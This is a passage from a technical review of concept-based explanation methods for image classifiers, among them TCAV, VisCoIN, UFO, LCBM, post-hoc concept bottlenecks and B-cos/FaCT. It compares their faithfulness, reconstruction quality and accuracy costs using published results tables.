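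Kim, Han and Kwak tested the connections on 100 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50. They removed the earlier concepts in order of their calculated contribution and recorded how far the match with the later concept fell. They also ran the test in reverse, adding concepts one by one. Of the methods they compared, integrated gradients gave the steepest fall in the first test and the fastest rise in the second.

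That supports their choice of method, but it doesn't show that the graph fully accounts for the network. The graph explains rebuilt activations, which in one middle block had a relative reconstruction error of 0.69 and so left out about 47 percent of the original activations' squared length. Deletion at earlier layers also risks producing unusual activations. The researchers don't claim to have identified causes.

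The graph can still suggest where to look for a mistake. When ResNet-50 classified a tiger cat as a boxer dog, the graph showed features in the lower half of the picture leading through striped faces and legs to "tiger cat", while features in the upper half led to "boxer". In another picture, a deliberate alteration made the network classify a border collie as a sea slug. In the graph, the error came from a combination of ordinary concepts, including black and white stripes from the dog's fur and a wrinkle-like shape.

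### The last layer or an earlier one?

Explanations from the last layer are easy to check. If only one layer of weights follows, a user can add up the concepts' contributions and see exactly how much of the logit they leave unexplained. Surrogate measures such as SURF also work there.

TCAV is a poor choice at the last layer because each concept vector can only score 0 or 1 there, however large its effect. Nicolson and colleagues left this layer out of their ResNet-50 tests on ImageNet for that reason, but included it in the melanoma study. There, the concept "ruler" had a positive influence at an earlier layer and a negative one at the last. Part of that conflict may arise because a concept's influence can vary between pictures at the earlier layer but not at the last.

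Checking the arithmetic at the last layer also doesn't show how the network formed a concept. If the network mistakes a striped shirt for zebra fur, the last layer may show only a strong "zebra" concept, while an earlier layer could show that the evidence was a stripe texture.

Earlier layers can also keep details that later ones lose. In the melanoma network, the vectors for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate in later layers. These concepts depend on position, and the later vectors distinguished positions less clearly. Someone who tests only the last layer could therefore fail to detect a reliance on dark corners.

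The drawback is that a concept's effect then depends on all the layers that follow. A derivative measures the effect of only a tiny step, which can differ from the effect of a realistic change in the concept. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) instead take a full step along the concept vector and measure the change in the class probability.

One test used a network trained to find cancer in tissue images. The contrast of the cancerous training images had been raised so that the network would learn to rely on contrast. Slightly changing the contrast of new images then showed how sensitive each prediction was to it. Given two images, the method correctly identified the one with the more sensitive prediction 92 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for TCAV's derivative, which is no better than guessing. On pictures of clothing with altered textures,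 the method was correct 64 percent of the time and TCAV's derivative 53 percent.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting layers

1. Start from the question. To explain which concepts produced a class score, use the activations that enter the last layer of weights. To find out where a mistake began, or whether the network relies on a texture or a position, add earlier layers.

2. Choose the layers before seeing any importance scores. Pfau and colleagues used five, spaced evenly through the network. Layers with the same number can be at different stages of processing in different networks, so a comparison of classifiers should cover a range of depths in each.

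3. Check the concepts at each layer. For labelled concepts, this means testing the vectors on new pictures and training them several times. Nicolson and colleagues kept only layers where accuracy was at least 90 percent in their main experiments. For extracted concepts, report the activation reconstruction error and how much the concepts change between runs.

4. Compare every score with the scores of random vectors at the same layer, and correct for the number of tests. With five independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 percent. A threshold of 1 percent per test brings it back to about 5 percent. The choice of test matters too, because Pfau and colleagues found that TCAV's standard significance test accepted every concept in two sets that should have been irrelevant, while theirs accepted none after correction.

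5. Measure the size of the effect as well as its direction. At the last layer, use the exact contributions. At earlier layers, take a real step along the concept vector and record the change in the logit. Set the step as a fixed percentage of the average activation length, since activations can be much larger at one layer than at another.

6. Report every layer tested, including those that disagree, along with the exact cut point and the method used to find the concepts. If two layers still disagree after repeated runs, test the layers between them or trace the connections for individual pictures. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement. In a comparison of classifiers, report whether their ranking changes with the layer.

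## What is traded away when concepts are learned on top of a pretrained classifier?

A researcher can freeze a trained classifier and train a small network on its activations to predict the class through concepts, instead of extracting concepts from the classifier directly. The concepts can be trained for three aims: matching the original classifier's accuracy, holding enough information to reconstruct the image, and explaining the decision faithfully. In most published tests, accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. Reconstructing the image conflicts more sharply with faithfulness. High accuracy also doesn't show that the concepts mean what their labels suggest.

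### Why the aims conflict

A class label depends on very little of what a picture shows. Suppose two bird species differ only in beak color, and the beak covers 1 percent of the picture. A network limited to one concept could use it to represent the beak, which would give perfect predictions but a poor reconstruction of the picture. Representing the background instead would improve the reconstruction but make the predictions useless. More concepts would reduce this conflict, but the user would have more to read.

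Faithfulness can conflict with the other two aims. If the original classifier distinguishes bird species by their usual backgrounds, a faithful explanation has to show that, even if a beak concept would predict the labels better.

Reconstructing the image is still useful when nobody has labelled the concepts. If a generator can turn concept values into an image, a user can change one value and see what that concept stands for. Low activation reconstruction error is a different goal, since it can be achieved without producing an image.

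### How VisCoIN works

Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, pursue all three aims in a system called VisCoIN. It uses two fixed networks, a classifier (ResNet-50 in the main experiments) and StyleGAN2-ADA, which generates realistic pictures from lists of numbers. Training adjusts only three small networks that connect them:

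1. The concept network reads the classifier's activations at three depths: after the second and third of ResNet-50's four groups of blocks, and just before the end of the fourth. It outputs a 3 × 3 grid of non-negative amounts for each concept. There are 64 concepts for faces and 256 for birds or cars.
2. The predictor takes the largest amount in each concept's grid and applies one layer of weights to get the class scores.
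3. The translator converts the concept amounts into input for the generator, which rebuilds the picture.

Let p(x) be the original classifier's class probabilities for picture x, q(x) the predictor's probabilities, and x̃ the rebuilt picture. The first main loss is

L_output = α CE(q(x), p(x))

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. This term trains the predictor to copy the classifier rather than the true labels. The second main loss is

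L_image = ‖x̃ − x‖² + ‖x̃ − x‖₁ + β LPIPS(x̃, x) + γ CE(p(x̃), p(x))

The first two terms compare the pictures pixel by pixel, using squared and absolute differences. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, using another network's activations. The last term runs the original classifier on the rebuilt picture and penalizes any change in its output. The weights α, β and γ balance the terms.

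Smaller penalties keep most concept amounts near zero, discourage concepts from relying on the same features, and keep the generator's input close to its average.

To interpret a concept, the user multiplies its amount by up to 4 and compares the generated pictures. Raising one bird concept enlarged a red eye. But a concept can change more than one feature, as one face concept affected both squinting and beards.

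### What VisCoIN keeps and loses

The table gives the main results. Lower LPIPS means that the rebuilt pictures look more like the originals, and higher faithfulness is better.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | VisCoIN accuracy | LPIPS | Faithfulness | Faithfulness, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, young or old | 87.71% | 87.71% | 0.405 | 0.171 | 0.018 |
| Birds, 200 species | 80.56% | 79.44% | 0.545 | 0.146 | 0.007 |
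| Cars, 196 models | 82.28% | 79.89% | 0.488 | 0.118 | 0.016 |

Accuracy drops by between 0 and 2.4 percentage points. Even with similar accuracy, the two networks can make different decisions. Given their accuracies on birds, they could in principle agree on as few as 60 percent of the pictures. Real agreement is probably much higher, since the predictor learns to copy the classifier, but Parekh and colleagues don't report it.

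VisCoIN's faithfulness score comes from a kind of deletion test. The test deletes every concept whose contribution to the class score is more than 0.2 times the largest contribution, generates a new picture from the rest, and runs VisCoIN's own predictor on it. The score is the median drop in the predicted class's probability, compared with a picture generated from all the concepts.

The predictor has one layer of weights, so the concepts' contributions already add up exactly to its class score. The test therefore mostly shows whether the generator draws what those concepts contribute, not whether the original classifier relies on the same concepts.

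Changing only the generator can change the faithfulness score a lot. On faces, replacing StyleGAN2-ADA with the older ProgressiveGAN raised faithfulness from 0.171 to 0.37, with the same classifier and almost no change in VisCoIN's accuracy. The reconstructed images looked less like the originals, with LPIPS rising from 0.405 to 0.453. Parekh and colleagues suggest that ProgressiveGAN's images change more strongly when a concept changes, which would raise the score.

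A poor generator can also make good concepts look unfaithful. FLINT, the predecessor of VisCoIN that *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) introduced, scored only 0.002 for faithfulness on birds. Its predictor correctly classified only 4.5 percent of the bird pictures FLINT rebuilt, compared with 58 percent for VisCoIN, so the class probability may have had little room to fall. On faces, which have only two classes, FLINT scored 0.201, slightly above VisCoIN.

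Which method reconstructs images better depends on the measure. FLINT had a lower squared pixel error than VisCoIN on all three datasets, but its images looked less like the originals as measured by LPIPS. A blurred image can have a low pixel error because it avoids large errors at any one pixel.

VisCoIN's LPIPS scores also overstate how well its concepts rebuild the picture, because some of the information bypasses them. The generator takes 14 lists of numbers, which control features from coarse to fine, and VisCoIN computes five of them from separate values that aren't used in the prediction. Without this bypass, LPIPS on birds worsened from 0.545 to 0.584. Matching the classifier and rebuilding the picture evidently competed for the concepts' limited capacity, and the bypass eased this by carrying some of the picture information separately.

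### Changing the loss weights

The clearest evidence of a conflict comes from the bird dataset, where Parekh and colleagues varied γ, the weight on keeping the classifier's output the same for the rebuilt picture as for the original.

| γ | Faithfulness | LPIPS | Squared pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.520 | 0.142 |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 0.146 | 0.545 | 0.161 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.607 | 0.192 |
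| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.634 | 0.209 |

As γ rises, faithfulness improves but the pictures get worse. Parekh and colleagues suggest that a large γ leads the generator to add spurious features that the classifier responds to, so the picture gets the right class but looks less like the original. A higher score could then reflect better cues for the classifier rather than concepts that describe its decision better. The score of 0.001 without the γ term is also hard to interpret. Those pictures looked most like the originals, but the predictor may not have recognized the birds in them, in which case the class probability was already too low to fall much.

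Other settings affected accuracy and image quality on the same dataset. In this table, α is the weight on copying the classifier, and the sparsity weight penalizes large concept amounts.

| Change from the chosen settings | Accuracy | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.44% | 0.545 |
| α of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 76.90% | 0.545 |
| α of 2 instead of 0.5 | 79.63% | 0.586 |
| Sparsity weight of 20 instead of 0.2 | 76.00% | 0.629 |
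| 64 concepts instead of 256 | 78.91% | 0.624 |
| 512 concepts instead of 256 | 79.78% | 0.537 |

With about 5,800 test pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly half a point, so only the two drops of about 3 points are clear. Cutting the number of concepts to a quarter hardly affected accuracy but made the generated pictures much worse. Sixty-four concepts can hold most of the information the predictor uses to tell 200 species apart, but not enough for the generator to redraw the bird.

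Accuracy and faithfulness didn't conflict in these runs. Both fell when Parekh and colleagues trained the predictor on the true labels instead of the classifier's outputs. Accuracy fell slightly, to 78.89 percent, and faithfulness fell from 0.146 to 0.076.

### Does a better classifier make pictures harder to rebuild?

A better classifier might discard more of the detail that is irrelevant to the class, since training doesn't directly preserve it. Concepts computed from the classifier's late activations couldn't then restore that detail. Earlier layers keep more of the image, so using them as well should help. This is a plausible argument rather than a finding, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

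The claim about earlier layers is the best supported, since later layers can't add information about the picture. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) trained a second network to rebuild pictures from each layer of AlexNet, to measure how much information was lost. It then let AlexNet's own weights adapt to rebuilding, which produced far better pictures from the fully connected layers than the fixed weights did. The gap is an estimate of how much of the picture AlexNet loses because it learned to classify.

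*Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) found a similar pattern in small classifiers. The two convolutional layers kept most of the information in the picture, while the fully connected layer ignored many changes in fine and medium-scale detail.

VisCoIN's design follows the same reasoning. FLINT read two late layers of a ResNet-18, and Parekh and colleagues had VisCoIN read an earlier one as well, to improve image reconstruction. They report no run without the earlier layer, so how the choice of layers affects VisCoIN was not tested.

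Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much of an image a classifier's activations preserve, so the claim that a more accurate classifier discards more is the weak step in the argument. Suppose a classifier's activation has two channels, one for beak color and one for background, and its head gives the background a weight of zero. A second classifier is identical except that it has no background channel. The two make the same predictions and are equally accurate, but only the first keeps the information needed to reconstruct the background.

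Architecture and training also affect how much image detail can be recovered from a classifier's logits. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructed images from the logits alone. The reconstructions were much better for classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks than for ordinary ones, and a ResNet seemed to keep more geometric detail than an Inception network. The study attributes earlier failures to reconstruct images to weak methods rather than missing information, so a poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the classifier discarded the detail.

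Parekh and colleagues provide a limited comparison of classifiers on the bird dataset.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | VisCoIN accuracy | LPIPS | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.56% | 79.44% | 0.545 | 0.146 |
| ResNet-101 | Not reported | 79.44% | 0.542 | 0.202 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.66% | 85.86% | 0.582 | 0.081 |

The ViT was the most accurate classifier and gave the worst pictures by LPIPS, which fits the argument. But VisCoIN used only the ViT's final layer, compared with three layers of each ResNet. The ViT was also pretrained differently, and only its head was fine-tuned on birds. Parekh and colleagues think using more of its layers could improve the results. If so, the ViT's score reflects the choice of layer at least as much as its accuracy.

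ResNet-101 did slightly better than ResNet-50 on LPIPS and clearly better on faithfulness, at the same VisCoIN accuracy. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to better hidden layers in the larger network. This comparison doesn't support the idea that stronger classifiers give worse pictures, but without ResNet-101's original accuracy, it can't refute that idea either. A fair test would train VisCoIN on the same layers of one classifier, using checkpoints that differ in accuracy.

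### Choosing between faithful and simple concepts

A concept explanation can also lose faithfulness when it becomes simpler. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, let the user choose the balance. Their method learns one function from the classifier's activations to concepts with human labels, and another from the concepts to the classifier's output. It minimizes

λ₁ L_mimic + λ₂ L_align

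where L_mimic measures how badly the explanation copies the classifier, L_align measures how badly the concepts match their labels, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

The user can require the explanation to match all of the classifier's scores or only its predicted class. The concepts can be yes-or-no labels, probabilities or unrestricted numbers. Ramaswamy and colleagues define yes-or-no concepts as the most understandable, but they didn't test this on people.

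The classifier is a ResNet-18 that recognizes scenes, and the explanations use up to 32 concepts. Its last layer was adapted to sort scenes into 2 or 16 broad groups. The original 365 classes were also kept, and 20 of them were explained. The table gives the average distance between the explanation's output and the classifier's, where lower is better.

| Classes | All scores, yes-or-no | All scores, unrestricted | Predicted class, yes-or-no | Predicted class, unrestricted |
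|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.20 | 0.93 | 7.13 | 15.08 |
| 16 | 2.95 | 1.26 | 12.59 | 9.81 |
| 365 | 4.12 | 2.20 | 60.43 | 23.80 |

When the explanation had to match all the scores, unrestricted concepts were always more faithful than yes-or-no concepts. When it had to match only the predicted class, yes-or-no concepts were more faithful for two classes. The distances in the last two columns are hard to interpret. They must involve raw scores, because probabilities are never more than about 1.41 apart, and training on the predicted class alone doesn't require the explanation's scores to be on the same scale as the classifier's.

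The yes-or-no version also takes its concept values from the human labels rather than the activations, so it can show that the classifier tends to predict "bedroom" when a bed is present, but not whether the network detects the bed. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that unrestricted numbers, in contrast, may carry information about things other than the named concept, which would help the explanation copy the classifier without making it easier to understand.

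The choice of goal affected which concepts the explanation used. With yes-or-no labels, the three most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow when the explanation matched all the scores (building counted against the class), and cap, buffet and saucepan when it matched only the prediction. Across all the settings, two explanations of a class typically shared one or two of their ten most important concepts. Some of this disagreement arose because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed correlated concepts separately for each type of concept value, so the candidate concepts differed. This can't explain the bedroom example, because both explanations used yes-or-no labels.

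All of these results come from one ResNet-18, so they can't show whether a different architecture would make the conflict milder.

### Giving each concept more room

If one number per concept is too little for both prediction and rebuilding, a model could use several. The Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), from *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025), uses a small network on top of a frozen backbone to produce a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each concept. The model compares the embedding with a learned prototype to get the probability that the concept is present, then switches the concept on or off.

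Training maximizes

E[log P(x | c)] + E[log P(y | c)] − KL(Q(c | x) ‖ P(c))

The first term rewards rebuilding the picture x from the concepts c, and the second rewards predicting the class y. In the third, Q(c | x) is the model's estimate of which concepts are present. The KL divergence measures how far this estimate is from P(c), a preset distribution for how often concepts should be present. De Santis and colleagues average the estimate over a batch of pictures, so that a concept can be clearly present in some and absent from others.

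They tested LCBM with two backbones. The table compares its accuracy in percent with that of an ordinary classifier.

| Dataset (number of concepts) | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, LCBM | ViT-B/32, ordinary | ViT-B/32, LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits (10) | 98.58 | 97.25 | 98.42 | 97.80 |
| Sums of two digits (10) | 73.51 | 75.44 | 64.02 | 61.25 |
| CIFAR-10 (15) | 81.50 | 81.33 | 94.62 | 94.06 |
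| CIFAR-100 (20) | 59.51 | 57.92 | 80.34 | 78.66 |
| Tiny ImageNet (30) | 57.61 | 57.79 | 73.01 | 71.93 |
| Skin lesions (14) | 82.17 | 81.82 | 89.83 | 89.43 |
| Birds (112) | 67.96 | 60.52 | 78.65 | 78.05 |

De Santis and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as always less than 1 to 2 percent, but on birds it was 7.4 points with ResNet-18 and 0.6 points with the ViT. The ViT, the stronger backbone, didn't generally reduce the loss. On five of the other six datasets, LCBM did worse relative to the ordinary classifier with the ViT than with ResNet-18, though mostly by less than a point.

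LCBM reconstructed images with lower squared pixel error than two earlier models on six datasets, and roughly matched the better of them on birds. On Tiny ImageNet, its error was 0.72, against 1.10 for the next-best model. De Santis and colleagues don't give separate errors for the two backbones, so we can't tell from these results whether the more accurate backbone made images harder to reconstruct.

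With the extra room, the user sees less of what the model uses. Thirty concepts with 128 numbers each make 3,840 in total, while ResNet-18's pooled activations have only 512. A concept's weight also depends on its embedding, so the same concept can count for a class in one picture and against it in another. The contributions still add up exactly for each picture, but the user can't tell from the embedding why a concept got its weight.

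In a study with 72 participants, people picked out the picture that didn't belong to a concept up to 25 percentage points more often with LCBM than with BotCL, an earlier model that also learns its concepts without labels. This is evidence that people can recognize LCBM's concepts, but the study didn't test whether they could work out the weights.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

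Post-hoc concept bottleneck models keep a pretrained backbone fixed, use its activations to score how strongly each named concept is present, and train a new head on those scores. Their accuracy is often close to the original classifier's. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that we can infer little about the concepts from this accuracy. They call a concept "faithful" if it matches its intended meaning on the pictures being classified, whereas in the rest of this section the word refers to the decision.

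When the concept vectors were replaced with random ones and only the head was trained, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck as the number of random vectors grew. On CIFAR-100, models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random vectors.

The trained head can undo the random mixing, as a learned surrogate can. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the original head has weights (1, −1), so the logit is 2. Two arbitrary "concepts" compute a₁ + 2a₂ = 5 and 2a₁ − a₂ = 5. A new head with weights −0.2 and 0.6 gives −1 + 3 = 2. It would reproduce the original logit for any other activation too, so the accuracy would stay the same even if the two concepts were called "wing" and "beak".

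Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations lie in an m-dimensional linear subspace, m random vectors are almost always enough for a suitable head to recover the original prediction exactly. Real activations lie in such a subspace only approximately, but m can be much smaller than the number of channels, so a modest list of concepts may be enough.

To check the concepts' meaning directly, they used Elements, the artificial pictures with known shapes, colors and textures. They compared a trained head with a fixed head that applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, and so works only if the concepts are right. Random guessing among the 36 classes would be right about 3 percent of the time.

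| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
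| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head hid every failure in the concepts. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from text descriptions, had 85 percent concept accuracy, but its concepts were almost useless. It rarely detected the artificial shapes and textures, yet its accuracy stayed high because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so "absent" was usually the right answer.

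Random label errors did little harm because they averaged out during training. For a linear concept layer, the condition for learning the right concepts is that

E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) h(x)] = 0

for every concept and every channel, where c̃ is the label used for training, c* is the correct label, and h is the channel's activation. If a labelling network marks "boat" whenever it sees water, its errors go along with the channels that respond to water, and the concept vector picks up water as well.

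This correlation doesn't reliably identify the best source of labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion because its correlation was lowest, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But Grounding DINO's concepts did worst with the fixed head. The size of the errors also matters, as does whether a network misses concepts that are present.

Their check for unsuitable training pictures is more convincing. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the activations of the concept pictures from those of the task pictures. If it separates them easily, the concept vectors probably won't transfer. On Elements, the resulting measure of separability correlated at above 0.9 with the drop in concept accuracy on the task pictures. In a smaller test with photographs of birds, the correlation was above 0.85. The check needs no concept labels for the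 task pictures.

Even error-free concepts don't guarantee an accurate explanation. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the vectors on correct labels from the task, the concepts had no errors, but the trained head still used extra information that leaked through the concept amounts. The weight on "red" could therefore partly reflect something other than color.

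## Can a classifier be built so that its concept explanations are exact, and what does it cost?

Researchers can make concept explanations exact by building a classifier whose later layers receive only its concepts and compute each output as a sum over those concepts. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this with three networks in *FaCT*. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than 3 percent compared with the same networks without the concepts. However, the explanations are exact only for the new classifiers, and people can't recognize all of the concepts.

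### Layers that are linear for each input

FaCT starts from a B-cos network, a design that *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended it to most current architectures. A unit in a B-cos network computes

output = (ŵ · x) |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

where x is the unit's input, ŵ is its weight vector scaled to length 1, and B is a number that the designer chooses. If B is 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. If B is larger, the unit responds weakly unless its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights.

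Suppose B is 2, the weights are (1, 0) and the input is (3, 4). An ordinary linear unit would output 3. The cosine of the angle between the input and the weights is 0.6, so the B-cos unit multiplies 3 by 0.6 and outputs 1.8, the same as a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). For the input (3, 0), the cosine is 1, so the output is 3 and the equivalent weights are (1, 0). The equivalent linear weights therefore depend on the input.

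For a given image, a stack of such layers is equivalent to a single matrix, so each output is a sum with one term per input value. Biases would add terms that don't come from any input value, so Böhle and colleagues remove them from the layers, including the normalization layers.

Exactness alone is easy to get. A ReLU network without biases also gives an exact sum, because each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0. But the weights in that sum generally have no clear interpretation, according to *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the B-cos design to graphs. In a B-cos network, a unit reaches its maximum output only when its weights line up with its input, so training the network to give a class a high logit pushes the weights toward patterns that occur in pictures of that class.

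### Putting the concepts inside the network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take a pretrained B-cos network, keep its weights fixed and insert an SAE without biases after one of its blocks. At each position, the SAE keeps only the few largest concept amounts. The later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations.

In the first worked example, where the concepts accounted for 3.4 and the true logit was 3, FaCT's logit would be 3.4. The concepts still don't describe the leftover part of the activation, but the classifier no longer uses that part. A poor set of concepts therefore lowers accuracy instead of leaving a gap in the explanation.

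### Why the contributions add up

Let h_j be the activation at grid position j. The amount of concept k there is

u_jk = m_jk (e_k · h_j)

where e_k holds the encoder's weights for the concept, and m_jk is 1 if the SAE keeps the concept at that position and 0 otherwise. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ_j = Σ_k u_jk v_k, where v_k is the concept vector. For this picture, the later layers amount to a set of weights r_j for each class, so the logit is

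L = Σ_j r_j · ĥ_j = Σ_k [Σ_j u_jk (r_j · v_k)]

The term in brackets is the contribution of concept k. These contributions add up exactly to the logit, whichever layer holds the SAE.

The same substitution works back to the pixels. The earlier layers give h_j = G_j x, where x lists the picture's input numbers and G_j is a matrix for this picture. The total amount of concept k is then

Σ_j u_jk = Σ_i x_i [Σ_j m_jk (e_kᵀ G_j)_i]

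Each term is the contribution of one input number, so a user can see which pixels produced a concept without enlarging a coarse grid. The same method gives the contribution of one concept to another between two SAEs at different depths. In a picture of a school bus, an early "curve" concept supplied 2.9 percent of a later "wheel" concept.

In vision transformers, the sum over pixels misses part of the output. These networks add a vector to each patch to mark its position, and Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that part of the output comes from those vectors. The derivation in *FaCT* has no term for that part. The sum over concepts still holds because the position vectors enter the network before the SAE.

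### An exact sum doesn't predict the effect of removing a concept

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. An explanation counts as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions on the model, within a set tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for those interventions.

FaCT doesn't guarantee this, because removing a concept changes the weights that the later layers apply to the others. In the B-cos unit above, with concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in amounts of 3 and 4, the first concept contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But removing the second raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because the remaining activation points in the same direction as the weights.

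Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran deletion tests on 400 ImageNet pictures. Removing concepts in order of their contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than removing them in order of their derivatives or Sobol indices, especially at earlier layers. This supports the ranking of the concepts, but it doesn't show that the size of a contribution predicts the effect of removing that concept. The Sobol indices were also at a disadvantage, because CRAFT normally estimates them from 32 sets of random samples, and with thousands of concepts the researchers could use only 4. Even that took more than 32,000 runs per picture.

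### The accuracy cost of B-cos layers

FaCT can lose accuracy in two places, the B-cos layers and the SAE. Böhle and colleagues measured the loss from the B-cos layers on ImageNet. They also tested heatmaps by arranging pictures of nine classes in a grid and measuring what share of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right picture. Random heatmaps would score about 11 percent on this grid, and 25 percent on the four-picture grid they used for transformers.

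The table compares the B-cos networks' own pixel contributions with integrated gradients, which works on any network. ViT_C-S is a small vision transformer that begins with four convolutional layers.

| Network | B-cos accuracy (%) | Change from standard (points) | Own heatmaps (%) | Integrated gradients, B-cos network (%) | Integrated gradients, standard network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | −1.4 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
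| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | −0.2 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 79.5 | −1.4 | 86.2 | 45.2 | 27.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6 | −0.8 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5 | −5.0 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ViT_C-S | 74.5 | −1.2 | 87.4 | 57.0 | 41.5 |

The last two columns are good evidence that the classifier itself affects its explanations. Integrated gradients scored more than twice as high on the B-cos ResNet-50 as on the standard one, although their accuracies differed by only 0.2 points. The B-cos networks also had a different training objective and color encoding, so the layers may not account for the whole difference. These scores are for heatmaps, so the result may not apply to concept-based explanations.

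The longer training recipe raised accuracy by 3.6 points for both ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, but it lowered their heatmap scores by 4 and 6 points, respectively.

ConvNeXt loses the most accuracy in the table. Böhle and colleagues point out that its designers carefully tuned the training recipe for the standard version, and expect similar tuning to help the B-cos version. Small transformers also lose a lot of accuracy. The smallest plain ViT loses 10.3 points, while the largest loses 0.7.

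Some of the loss in accuracy may come from removing the biases, since a standard ResNet-50 trained without them reached about 73.5 percent, less than the B-cos version. But someone choosing a classifier would still compare the B-cos network with a standard one that has biases.

### The accuracy cost of the concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues inserted SAEs at several depths of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT_C-S. They graph the accuracy for each layer and give the largest drop from the original B-cos network as "< 3%". Adding this to the losses in the table puts the total accuracy loss below about 4.5 points for all three networks.

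Earlier layers need more concepts to reach the same accuracy. In the two convolutional networks, the chosen SAEs keep 16 concepts per position after the last block and 32 after each of the two blocks before it. The transformer's SAEs keep 32 after each of its last three blocks. For the SAE placed after the fourth of the transformer's ten blocks, the researchers had to try 64 because smaller numbers gave low accuracy.

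An exact explanation can therefore be long. With 16 concepts at each of ResNet-50's 49 final positions, up to 784 different concepts could be active in one picture. Far fewer are needed to cover 80 percent of the positive contributions to a logit, but an explanation limited to those concepts no longer gives the exact sum.

The extra computing time is small. A B-cos DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 pictures, and the FaCT versions took 108 to 112.

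### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

To test whether a concept responds to similar things in different pictures, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced the C²-score. It uses DINOv2 to describe what each concept highlights. For picture I, the description is

E_I = Σ_p a_p d_p

where d_p is DINOv2's feature vector at pixel p, and a_p is that pixel's share of the concept's heatmap. If a wheel concept highlights wheels in every picture, these descriptions should be similar. The consistency of a concept is

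Σ_{I≠J} s_I s_J cos(E_I, E_J)

where s_I is the share of the concept's total activation that occurs in picture I. The C²-score is the average consistency of all the concepts minus the consistency of a random heatmap.

| Network | SAE position | Score for single channels | Score for FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Last block | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Third of four blocks | 0.11 | 0.39 |
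| ResNet-34, birds | Third of four blocks | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, birds | Last block | 0.32 | 0.58 |

On birds, accuracy fell by less than 1 percent. The channels and the concepts in each row come from the same B-cos network, so the improvement is due to the SAE. Testing whether B-cos layers make concepts more consistent would require a comparison with an SAE on a standard network.

FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT, but the score favors methods that share concepts between classes. A random heatmap has a consistency of about 0.0005 over all of ImageNet but averages 0.40 within a single class, because pictures of one class resemble each other. CRAFT finds concepts separately for each class, so its concepts can score at most about 0.60, while a shared concept can score almost 1. Dividing each score by its maximum would be fairer. The two methods also ran on different networks and used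 different kinds of heatmap.

### The user study

Thirty-eight volunteers rated the interpretability of concepts from DenseNet-121 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study included 100 early and 100 late FaCT concepts, along with 60 channels of the B-cos network. For each one, participants saw the ten pictures that activated it most, with heatmaps of the pixel contributions. Each FaCT concept also had a version without heatmaps, and no participant saw both versions of the same concept.

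People rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels at both depths. Each of the 38 participants' ratings of late concepts had a positive rank correlation with the C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. But the study asked people whether a concept seemed interpretable and didn't test whether they understood it. The experiment with six vision transformers showed that people can be confident about concepts and still do badly with them.

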